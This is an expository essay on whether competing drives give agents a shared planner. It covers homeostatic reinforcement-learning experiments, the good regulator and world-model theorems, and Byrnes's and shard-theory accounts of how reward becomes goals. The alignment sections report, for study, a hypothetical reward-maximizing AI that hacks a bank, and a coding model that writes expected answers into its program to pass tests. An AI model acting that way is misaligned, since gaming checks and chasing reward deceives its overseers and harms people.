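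Fixing a variable at 20, permanently 15 units from its set point, makes this difference much larger. If the variable stays in the single network's formula, as the published equation implies, it shrinks the rewards for correcting the other variables. Relieving one unit of a four-unit shortage, with the other needs met, would normally earn 7 but now earns 0.39. Relieving a one-unit shortage earns about 0.002 instead of 1. The rewards of the other three learners don't change. The single network may have failed to recover because it was a single network, or because it had almost no reward left to learn from. Rewarding it for reducing the sum of the four squared shortages would test which explanation is right.

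Dulberg and colleagues' later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to more environments. The design with separate learners again explored without being forced to and adapted better when the environment changed. It also balanced its variables well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes these advantages to the extra exploration and to more efficient internal representations.

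These results are evidence against the idea that competition for one body is enough to create a shared planner. Four needs competed for every move, and the better design kept them separate until the last step, when it added their values. Like the imaginary animal with separate action values for each drive, it worked without a world model or search.

But the evidence is weak, because the task gave the agent little use for a planner. The resources never moved or ran out. The discount factor was 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of an immediate one. Neither design had a world model. Fixing a variable also effectively removes a need, whereas a test for a goal-neutral planner would add one. If the agent began to need a fifth resource that it had often passed, a planner could go straight to it, while the separate learners would have to train a fifth network.

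An agent can combine separate learners through a learned arbiter instead of simple addition. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with specialised modules and an arbiter that learns how much control to give each one. In a task with a predator, where the most important objective kept changing, this agent did best on average among the designs tested, although the comparisons used only three and six training runs. The arbiter learned to give control decisively to one module at a time, but the paper notes that this does not guarantee it switched at the right moments. Still, an agent can learn to arbitrate between its modules without a shared planner.

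### A single network that walks and eats

A single network can learn to balance several needs without a separate learner for each. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained one network to control a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. The animal needed two nutrients, which it got from red and blue balls scattered around a walled field. Twenty times per simulated second, the network received the positions of the joints, the distances to nearby balls and the levels of the two nutrients, and set the force at each joint. It trained for about 150 million of these decisions, or nearly three months of simulated time.

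The animal was rewarded for reducing the squared distance between its nutrient levels and their set points, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. The reward had no term for walking or for balls. The animal learned to walk because it could not reach food otherwise, and it learned to choose food according to what its body lacked. A single network with no explicit planner can therefore pursue different goals as its internal state changes.

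Yoshida and colleagues also varied how the body used nutrients, without changing the reward formula. When the two nutrients were independent, the animals mostly chose the food that supplied whichever nutrient they were short of. When the body could turn a surplus of one nutrient into the other, they ate only when they were short of both, and they ate both foods. The same reward therefore produced different goals in different bodies. In another version, the researchers weighted a shortage of the blue nutrient up to sixteen times as heavily as a shortage of the red one, and the trained animals let their red nutrient drift further from its set point.

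A further test gave some indication of what the network had learned. The researchers stopped all learning and gave every ball the same mixture of nutrients, whatever its colour. When the mixture was mostly the red nutrient, the animals ended up with more of it than expected. Yoshida and colleagues suspect that animals short of the blue nutrient kept going after blue balls, as they had learned to do in training, and so took in more and more of the red nutrient.

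This mistake could come from a habit of choosing blue balls when blue nutrient is low, or from planning with the outdated belief that blue balls contain mostly blue nutrient. The researchers could distinguish the two by letting the animal discover what the balls now contained, then testing whether it immediately changed its choices in situations it had not met since the discovery. But they had stopped all learning, so the weights could not store any such discovery.

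### Agents with a planner built in

Most work on homeostatic agents has used learners without a world model, according to Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin. They propose an intermediate design in which the agent knows how its own body works but has to discover the outside world. Similarly, people can predict fairly well when they will next be hungry, even in a city where they don't know any restaurants.

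Laurencon and colleagues went further in 2021 and had an agent learn about both its body and its surroundings. Its environment contained four resources, and it became tired from moving and from going too long without sleep. One neural network learned to predict how each action would change the agent's body and surroundings. A second estimated how much discounted drive the agent would accumulate from any state. To choose an action, the agent used the first network to predict each action's immediate effect and the second to estimate the drive that would accumulate afterward. After training, the second network's estimates were lower near whichever resource the agent lacked.

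This agent could reuse part of what it knew for a new goal. If it suddenly had to seek warmth, its predictions of what actions do would still be valid, provided it had already learned how its actions affected its temperature. Its estimates of accumulated drive would no longer be valid, because it had learned them for the old needs. Laurencon and colleagues also warn that such an agent may fail to learn if it has too many internal variables. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) tested a later version with two resources. The programmers set no priorities for this version, and it had to learn for itself which need to serve first.

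Two studies from 2026 used agents that search ahead explicitly. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, put an agent on a six-by-six grid with food and water. Water tiles relieved the agent's thirst but gradually suffocated it. At each step, the agent compared every possible sequence of three actions by how close each was likely to bring its body to the preferred levels. In one version, the agent's signal for each need was correct 65% of the time. In another, the signal for whichever need seemed most urgent was correct 90% of the time and the others about 57%, which kept the total accuracy the same.

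With the same planner, agents that sensed their most urgent need more clearly survived to the end of 41% of trials, compared with 20% for agents that sensed every need equally well. Agents that sharpened the signal for their least urgent need did worse than both. An agent whose planner can serve several needs therefore still has to arbitrate between them. It has to find out which need is most pressing, and choosing which signal to sharpen is a kind of arbitration.

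In a follow-up, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, compared sharper sensing with changing what the agent preferred. As it became thirstier, for example, the planner gave more weight to reaching water. In this version a lack of oxygen was fatal too, and survival meant the average share of a 120-step episode that the agent completed:

| Version | Average share of the episode survived |
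|---|---|
| Equal sensing, fixed preferences | 0.56 |
| Preferences that change with need | 0.67 |
| Sharper sensing of the most urgent need | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The improvement from changing preferences alone was uncertain on the eleven original grids. Across 72 further grids, changing preferences raised survival by about 5 to 12 percentage points, averaged over agents with and without sharper sensing.

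Within its small world, this agent has a goal-neutral planner. When its preferences change, the same search finds a route to water instead of food, and the agent's knowledge of how to move around the grid stays the same. This confirms that one planner can serve several drives well. The experiment can't explain where such planners come from, because Grimbly and colleagues programmed the search and gave the agent a correct map of the food and water. It also can't show whether more needs make a planner more useful, because every version of the agent had the same three needs.

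The follow-up also found that an agent's preferences affected what it learned. The agents had to learn how their internal signals corresponded to their bodies' true state. Agents with changing preferences kept their needs further from dangerous levels, so they experienced fewer bodily states. They learned slightly more about those states but little about the rest. A planner that accepts any goal still depends on an accurate world model, and an agent that manages its current drives well may never gather the knowledge that a very different goal would require.

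## Two theorems on what a variety of goals requires of an agent

Unlike simulations with a built-in planner, two theorems start from how well an agent performs on many goals and show what it must have stored about its world, however the agent was produced.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady. For a thermostat, the system is the weather outside, the regulator's output is the heating setting, and the outcome is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible and used no needless randomness.

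Suppose that on cold days a thermostat picks at random between a setting that brings the room to 20°C and one that brings it to 23°C. The room's temperature would be more predictable if the thermostat always used the setting that gave the more common temperature. A good regulator therefore always responds to the same state of the system in the same way.

That is all Conant and Ashby proved. They called such a regulator a model because its output is a fixed function of the system's state, but the function can be trivial. If one setting keeps the room's temperature steady in all weather, a thermostat that never changes its setting counts as a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state.

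John Wentworth thought the original good regulator paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a math paper. His *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) sets out conditions under which a regulator does have to build a model.

### Storing a summary before knowing the problem

Wentworth's regulator first observes the system, perhaps imperfectly, and stores a summary of what it saw. Later it learns which of many possible problems it faces, and it must choose an action using only the summary and this new information. The summary has to be as small as possible while still allowing the best choice in every problem.

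Suppose an animal looks across a valley each morning and can tell from the colour of the grass how likely a distant pool is to hold water. In the evening it has to decide whether to walk there. It loses 1 unit by walking and gains $V$ units if it finds water that evening, so if the probability of finding water is $p$, walking is worthwhile when $pV$ is more than 1. If $V$ is always 2, the animal needs to remember only whether $p$ was above 0.5.

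Now suppose water may be worth 1.25, 2 or 5 units, depending on how thirsty the animal has become. The walk is then worthwhile when $p$ is above 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, respectively, so the animal has to remember which of four bands $p$ fell into. The best choice is still the same on mornings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, however thirsty the animal is, so the smallest summary does not distinguish them. But if water could also be worth 1.5 units, the animal would need to tell them apart, because at that value the walk would be worthwhile only when $p$ was above 0.67.

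With enough possible evenings, any two mornings with different probabilities will call for different choices on at least one of them, so the animal must store different summaries. Two mornings with the same probability never call for different choices, so the smallest summary treats them alike even if the grass looked different. Wentworth's proof applies this argument to any system. If $S$ is the state of the system, two observations $x$ and $x'$ get the same summary exactly when

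$$P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

The summary therefore contains the probability that the regulator should assign to each possible state of the system, and nothing else from the regulator's observations. Such a summary is much closer to what people normally mean by a model.

One drive was enough in this example because thirst at different strengths posed many different problems. But thirst alone would never make the animal remember whether the trees beyond the pool had fruit. Hunger would, so a second drive can broaden the animal's model.

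The result depends on storage using up resources. If it used none, the animal could remember the whole view and never work out a probability. Like the compactness argument, the result probably applies better to brains than to large networks. It also assumes that the regulator chooses perfectly, which no animal does.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Wentworth's theorem concerns what an agent must store about the state of its world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know about the effects of its actions. The paper assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see the current one. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

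The agent itself is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals string these together in order or offer alternatives, and the depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest string. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance:

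$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves half the time.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it shut. An outsider who doesn't know this probability can work it out by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both require the agent to pull the lever ten times, returning to it after each pull. If the agent first turns left, it succeeds only if the gate opens at most $k$ times, and if it first turns right, it succeeds only if the gate opens more than $k$ times. The outsider raises $k$ one step at a time and watches which way the agent turns.

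| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

With ten pulls, the best agent switches from right to left at 7. Richens and colleagues' procedure subtracts a half and divides by the number of pulls, giving an estimate of 0.65. With a hundred pulls, the best agent switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. An agent with a $\delta$ of 0.2 would still have to switch at 7 with ten pulls, because turning the wrong way at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance of success too much. If $\delta$ were 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75.

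The outsider can repeat this for every state, action and result, and so recover all the environment's transition probabilities. If $P$ is a true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, since each pull adds two subgoals and the first turn adds one. For a perfect agent at the lever, the bound is about 0.14. For any $\delta$ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it can keep the same failure rate on very long goals.

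Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals with a depth setting of 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.032 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But these agents, by design, learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not whether other kinds of agent develop one.

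### Goals that take only one step

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal it can achieve with its next action and still reveal nothing about how likely any result is. Suppose two levers open the gate equally often. Pulling the left one is optimal whether they both work 10% or 90% of the time, so an outsider who sees the agent pull it can't tell how often the levers work.

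This result covers every possible one-step goal, so having many goals makes a model of this kind necessary only if some of them take several steps. An animal with a hundred drives would not need one if it could satisfy each drive with a single action. The mice that chose between food and water spouts were close to this situation, since they could get either reward with a lick.

### Simpler goals and patchy models

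Two papers from 2026 change the conditions of the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and agents that cannot see the full state of the environment. It also shows that much simpler choices are enough. At the lever, the chance of ten openings in a row is 2.8%, of two failures in a row 9%, and of three failures in a row 2.7%. The best agent would therefore aim for two failures rather than ten openings, but for ten openings rather than three failures. From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the probability of opening is between about 0.70 and 0.76.

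Cifuentes also points out that the agent does not have to move intelligently to achieve the goals in the proof. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually get back to the lever as often as it needs to. The only skill it needs is judging, at the first step, which result is more likely. An agent with a table of a hundred first turns, followed by random wandering, could do as well as possible on every hundred-pull test at the lever. Cifuentes suggests that the theorem might fail if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly.

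Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is about equally competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent is imperfect and its choices depend only on its goal and current state, then for any failure rate $\delta$ below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent exceeds that rate. Small errors can compound. An agent that did 99% as well as the best policy on each of a hundred independent subgoals would do only 37% as well on all of them together.

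Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on them, its choices must closely match the true probability. But the tester needs to know that probability or have a good estimate of it. In a maze with 625 states, the agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers placed the key and door at transitions that had passed the test. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops.

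An animal that had always acted on the same few drives might have a similarly patchy model. It could use what it already knew to satisfy a new drive only if the new goal fell within the parts the model covered.

### A world model is not a planner

An agent can predict the results of its actions without being able to find actions that achieve a goal. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly how any move will change the board, but may not know how to win. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

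Even "encodes" means only that an outsider could calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices. The table of a hundred first turns encodes the lever's 0.7 in this sense, because its entries change from right to left at 70. Similarly, Wentworth's theorem determines what the animal must remember from the morning, but not how it uses that memory in the evening. With four bands of probability and three levels of thirst, the animal could look up its choice in a table of twelve entries.

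A table could not cover every goal that Richens and colleagues allow, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent of realistic size that did well on all of them would need a method that works for many goals. That conclusion would have to rest on Wentworth's informal argument about compactness, because neither theorem establishes it.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth says he would like to see a theorem showing that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of outcomes very likely contains both a world model and a search process, as separate parts. A proof that the system merely behaves as if it had them would not satisfy him, and he thinks the original good regulator theorem proves only that. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof.

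A commenter under the post doubted that the parts have to be separate. An agent could draw many possible models of the world at random and adjust its plan slightly for each one, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence. It would eventually reach the same plan as an agent with a separate model, but its overall view of the world would not be stored anywhere inside it.

Conversely, an agent can have a clear world model that plays no part in planning when it acts. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that engineers can use a learned model to generate simulated experience for training a policy. The trained policy can then act without searching through possible futures.

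### Regulators with no evident model

Some simple robots and simulated creatures perform their tasks with nothing inside them that looks like a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reconcile these cases with Conant and Ashby's slogan by redefining what it means to have a model. They call an agent a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which the agent and its environment stay within acceptable limits forever.

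If the agent and its environment never leave a set of such conditions, an observer can list the environment states that occur with each internal state of the agent in that set, and treat each list as the agent's belief about the environment's state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but the model can be trivial, as it is for a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so a "belief" that never changes.

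The definition also covers bodies that regulate themselves. Acceptable limits can include temperature, water and blood sugar together, so an animal might keep many needs in balance with a model as trivial as the doorstop's or as rich as the detective's. How well it balances them does not show which kind of model it has. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, because their agent must respond to goals that someone else can change, while a doorstop's goal is fixed.

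### What variety does for the hypothesis

An agent with a single goal may still have a model, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient for having one but not necessary. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer learns about the environment from the best policy for a single reward, provided the reward isn't the same in every state. If every possible environment is equally likely at first, the observer gains $n \log m$ bits, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits.

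A full description of that environment would need 1,900 separate probabilities, so 46 bits is a small part of a model. But the 46 bits are only what the policy reveals, and the agent may have stored much more.

The source of the goals also makes no difference to either theorem. In Wentworth's set-up, the later information could be a feeling of thirst, a request from a colleague or the discovery of a fallen tree on the path to food. Richens and colleagues' agent could get its goals from drives, instructions or a random list of tasks. Neither theorem involves several needs competing for one body, because the problem the agent will work on has already been chosen.

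This partly supports the claim that arbitration between drives favours a shared, goal-neutral planner. Drives that change unpredictably and take several steps to satisfy can supply the variety of goals that makes a model necessary. But the need for a model comes from that variety rather than from conflict between drives, and it doesn't extend to a shared planner.

The claim that only evolved drives produce such a planner becomes harder to defend. If drives matter because they give an agent varied goals, then equally varied instructions or training tasks should have the same effect. Richens and colleagues make a similar argument about evolution. They suggest that simple navigation tasks, which an animal had to get right the first time or die, could explain abilities that other researchers attribute to uncertain food supplies or complex societies. However, neither theorem refutes the claim,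 because neither shows that any particular source produces a planner. Refuting it would still require a working counterexample, which a network trained on a single game might provide.

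## Two accounts from alignment research of how reward becomes goals

The theorems describe an agent that has finished learning, so they can't explain how it came to have goals. Two accounts from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, try to describe that process. Both treat people as the best available example of an agent that learned its goals from reward, and use that example to predict what trained networks will want. In Steven Byrnes's account, innate drives determine what people want but have little to do with how well they plan. According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, training on even a single reward can leave an agent with several competing values.

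### The learning and steering parts of the brain

Byrnes's *Two subsystems*, part of an online series that he last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on circuits that the genome specifies. In mice, for example, one such circuit triggers an escape when a dark shape expands overhead, as a diving bird appears to.

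The steering part also sends rewards to the learning part. In Byrnes's simplified example, humans and squirrels have similar learning machinery, but humans pursue status and squirrels bury nuts because the two species get different rewards. Innate drives are the components of this reward. They have to be fairly crude, because the steering part has no direct access to the concepts that the learning part forms. The genome can't attach a reward to the neurons that represent debt or soy sauce, because learning determines which neurons those are. A goal such as getting out of debt therefore has to come from both drives and learned knowledge.

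Byrnes explains how the two parts interact in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). Suppose the chemist is hungry as she leaves the last talk of the day with an old friend she wants to impress. Her cortex generates the thought that they could walk to a noodle restaurant she has read about. The thought draws on her world model, which includes the way to the restaurant and her friend's taste in food.

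Other learned circuits, mostly in and around the striatum, then assess the thought. One large group predicts how good it is overall, and hundreds of much smaller groups predict particular bodily reactions, such as salivating. The steering part combines these predictions with signals about the state of her body to produce an evaluation. If the evaluation is good, she starts walking, but if it is bad, the thought loses its appeal and her cortex moves on to another. The evaluation also trains the circuits that made the predictions.

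Her wish to impress her friend comes from what Byrnes calls approval reward, which he explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). It is strongest when two people pay attention to each other. If the friend seems to feel good, the chemist feels good too, so she comes to want her friend to like her and what she does. This partly answers Sterelny's puzzle about status, because the steering part can respond to signs of another person's feelings without having a concept of rank.

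Made-up scores show how the same thoughts can lead to different choices:

| Thought | Hungry | Full | Hungry, without approval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a sandwich from the machine, alone | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Take the friend out for noodles | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Stay in the lobby and talk | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The chemist's knowledge of the restaurant is the same in every column. Her planner is goal-neutral in this sense, and the drives mainly affect how she scores the plans it produces. The planner and the drives aren't completely separate, because hunger also influences which thoughts come to mind, and past rewards have shaped the circuits that predict each thought's value. Byrnes's account also assumes a kind of common currency, since the steering part combines many drives into a single evaluation. That assumption wasn't needed to explain the mouse experiments.

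Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's account a remarkable synthesis of the research. The article's author was already inclined to agree, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

### Why the rats wanted salt but not sugar solution

Byrnes uses the loop to explain why rats approached the salt lever the first time they lacked sodium, while other rats did not work harder for sugar solution when they first became thirsty. He thinks a change in need can alter behaviour in two ways. One requires experience, as when a rat that has drunk sugar solution while thirsty learns to predict a high value for doing so again, but neither group had the relevant experience. The other is innate. The rat makes the same prediction as before, but its steering part responds differently. The salt lever always made the rats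 expect a salty taste, and when they lacked sodium, an inborn circuit responded to that expectation by making the lever attractive.

The thirsty rats presumably also had an inborn circuit that favours drinking. In Byrnes's account, this circuit did not help because no prediction of drinking reached it while the rat was at the lever. He proposes that predictions of bodily reactions fade within seconds or after a few intervening steps, while predictions of overall value last much longer. The salt lever withdrew after eight seconds and the squirt came immediately, whereas a rat that wanted sugar solution had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open its flap.

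Byrnes's everyday example is someone whose crush will go out with them only after they find a job. Two months later, the prospect of the date still motivates them to spell-check a cover letter, but it doesn't make their heart race while they do it.

Balleine's 1992 experiment supports the idea that timing matters. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they did not open the flap where the food normally arrived. The smell of food near the flap could explain this. However, a more careful 1995 study also found that tasting the food in the new state mattered more for distant outcomes than for almost immediate ones.

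This explanation came after the results, and Byrnes has changed his mind about them before. He now warns readers that his earlier post on the experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, contains many mistakes. But a test could prove his current explanation wrong. Robinson and Berridge think the rats' behavior depends on whether they are reacting to a signal or performing an action. If Byrnes is right that it depends on delay, rats that lack sodium for the first time should immediately press a lever that squirts salt solution straight into their mouths. They should also be much less attracted to a signal that comes ten seconds before the salt, even if they have learned its meaning equally well.

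If his account is right, a rat can have a goal-neutral planner and still fail to use it for a new need. The rat's learning part registers that sugar solution is coming, and its steering part contains the rule that drinking is good when the rat is thirsty. The rat acts sensibly only if the right prediction connects the two parts.

### Planning without human social drives

Byrnes thinks general intelligence needs very few drives. A learner probably needs curiosity early in training, and perhaps an inborn tendency to attend to things like speech, because curiosity alone might lead it to study the shapes of clouds forever. Later it can look for information because doing so has been useful. He thinks a planner can do without hunger, disgust, sympathy and guilt.

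Byrnes's evidence includes high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who had unusual social instincts but could carry out elaborate plans. He also compares the telencephalon's share of the brain across species, since most of this region belongs to the learning part. The share is 22% in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. He infers that flexible behaviour requires a great deal of learning tissue.

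This is only weak evidence against the idea that a general planner requires many drives. Sociopaths still get hungry, thirsty and tired, so they have many competing drives. The species compared also differ in much more than telencephalon size.

Byrnes is more worried about what an agent without social drives would want. Programmers can reward an agent for anything they can measure, such as the balance of a bank account. He expects this to work until the agent is capable enough to borrow money or hack the bank. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes a powerful agent that learns as the brain does but has no social drives. He calls it a "ruthless sociopath AI" because it pursues its reward, or something loosely related to it, with no concern for human welfare or social norms.

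The last column of the table shows a mild version of this. Without approval reward, the chemist leaves her friend in the lobby and buys a sandwich. She could still predict that noodles would please her friend, and would use that knowledge if the friend were paying.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that artificial superintelligence of this kind would differ systematically from today's language models. The post is a dialogue in which an optimist objects that Byrnes has no evidence, and Byrnes replies that current models provide no such evidence either way. That is a fair answer, but it means his prediction depends heavily on his theory of the brain. He also has strong doubts that approval reward would work in an advanced AI.

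### How one reward can produce several values

AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes shard theory as a perspective on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. The theory's picture of the brain resembles Byrnes's. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview, describes the cortex as a network trained by reinforcement from hardwired circuits below it.

A shard is a learned tendency that becomes active in certain situations and influences what the agent does. A child who has often enjoyed juice, for example, may develop a juice shard. When it is active, it "bids" for plans that the child expects to lead to juice, meaning it makes those plans more likely. Other shards may bid for other plans at the same time.

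Neuroscientists have described something similar in the lamprey, a fish whose brain has separate regions for fleeing, tracking prey and attaching to rocks. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, and the region with the strongest signal controls what the fish does. This supports the idea of bidding, but not the claim that reward creates the bidders.

The usual formula for reinforcing an action makes that claim easier to see. In a simple policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, each weight $w$ changes by

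$$\Delta w = \alpha R\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the agent gave action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The reward only scales the change, so the agent doesn't need to observe it or know what it is.

Suppose a robot in a kitchen can pick up litter or do nothing. It picks up litter with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, where $w$ is a weight that starts at 0, so the probability starts at 50%. If $\alpha$ and $R$ are both 1, picking up litter once raises the weight to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. After the third time, the weight is about 1.17 and the probability is 76%. In a greenhouse, a different weight controls watering. The robot gets the same reward for watering a plant once, so that weight rises from 0 to 0.5.

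Now someone puts a wilting plant in a littered kitchen, and both tendencies become active. If the robot chooses by the same rule, it picks up litter 55% of the time, waters the plant 28% and does nothing 17%. Both jobs earned the same reward, so the two tendencies differ in strength only because of the robot's training history.

These are habits rather than values, because the robot reacts to what is in front of it. Shard theory also claims that in an agent with a world model, such tendencies come to favour plans based on their predicted results. The formula doesn't guarantee that. The theory is also vague about what counts as a single shard. One reader who thinks it is broadly correct asked for a more precise definition, and asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether that number changes over time.

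### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

Turner concludes that agents trained this way will not mainly aim at reward. When a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, and those concerned rubbish and bins. The robot may later discover a button that delivers reward directly, but training has not given it a tendency to press the button. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it could make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

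Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. He is replying to the common objection that selecting for high reward must produce agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object in the room, training equally favours reaching the goal, reaching red objects and getting reward, so we can't tell from selection alone which of these the agent will pursue elsewhere.

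Turner proposes testing whether reward itself is an agent's goal by offering the agent a choice between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward. Many cases that people call "reward hacking" don't settle this. For example, a coding model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but its goal might not be the reward itself.

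Turner made this argument about policy-gradient methods that do not use a world model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a dispute with the writer gwern, who argues that a broad range of other algorithms do aim at reward. An agent comes closer to aiming at reward if it learns to predict its reward and then searches for the action with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans in this way with unlimited computing power, would seek reward.

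Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that an agent would form other values before it had any idea of reward, much as children come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models have already read about reward by the time reward training begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward an agent's main aim.

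Byrnes's account is somewhere between Turner's and gwern's. In his model of the brain, a thought is appealing if it resembles thoughts that led to reward in the past, so people can value a friend or a piece of music without wanting reward itself. But the steering part of the brain keeps scoring new thoughts and retraining the predictions of which thoughts lead to reward, which keeps the agent's goals closer to its reward than in Turner's account.

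### How separate tendencies could come to share a planner

Richard Ngo complains in *ricraz's shortform* that advocates of shard theory are so determined to reject the picture of a single-minded maximiser that they ignore the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Thane Ruthenis proposes an answer in *Value Formation* (2022). In his model, a general planner connects to the channel that settles conflicts between an agent's heuristics.

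Ruthenis thinks the world model also starts out as separate pieces. One heuristic may recognise cats and another mice, but the presence of a cat affects the chance of finding a mouse, so the agent predicts better if it combines their information.

Ruthenis gives two reasons why training probably won't aim a new planner directly at whatever earns reward, though in principle it could. The agent may have no concept of what earns the reward, and a planner that took over immediately would lose the skills stored in the heuristics. Training makes small changes that each help immediately, and the easiest such change is for the heuristics to set the planner's problems. The heuristics can also make the planner less likely to consider certain plans, or override its decision, as when someone jumps back from a threat before thinking.

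The planner then starts to work out what the heuristics are for. A camper who becomes alert at crunching sounds in the forest may realise that this alertness protects them from ambush. Once avoiding an ambush is an explicit goal, the camper can plan to avoid one by watching for movement in the grass and camping away from a noisy waterfall.

Goals can also merge. In Ruthenis's example, a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows concludes that he really values signs of high status, and is then just as happy with yachts and champagne. The order of events also affects which goals form. Someone who has read about spiders for years in a country with few of them may decide that they love spiders, then move abroad and find that real ones terrify them. If they had encountered real spiders first, they might never have come to love them.

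One critic doubted that a separate planner would take control and thought the search machinery more likely to grow out of the heuristics. For example, five heuristics that all depend on whether the agent can cross a room might come to share one way of working that out. Ruthenis replied that a planner with a single goal can build whatever heuristics a new environment requires, so training in varied environments should favour such a planner. Neither side had evidence from a trained network.

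In both versions, several tendencies come to share a planner, like the drives in the original hypothesis, even though a single reward could have produced all of these tendencies.

### Whether the number of signals fixes the number of goals

None of these accounts predicts that an agent will have one learned goal for each innate signal. In Byrnes's account, a few drives combine with a lifetime of knowledge to produce countless explicit goals. An agent rewarded only for its bank balance could want to find a job, repay a loan and learn accounting. These goals would all serve the same end, so if two conflicted, the agent would probably choose whichever it expected to raise the balance more.

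Shard theory predicts that some of the goals will become independent of that end. An agent that often earned money through accounting might come to value accounting itself and keep doing it even when another job paid better. Ruthenis expects the number of goals to rise as heuristics multiply, then fall as the planner merges them. An agent with many innate drives could therefore end up with a few general goals, while one trained on a single reward could have many.

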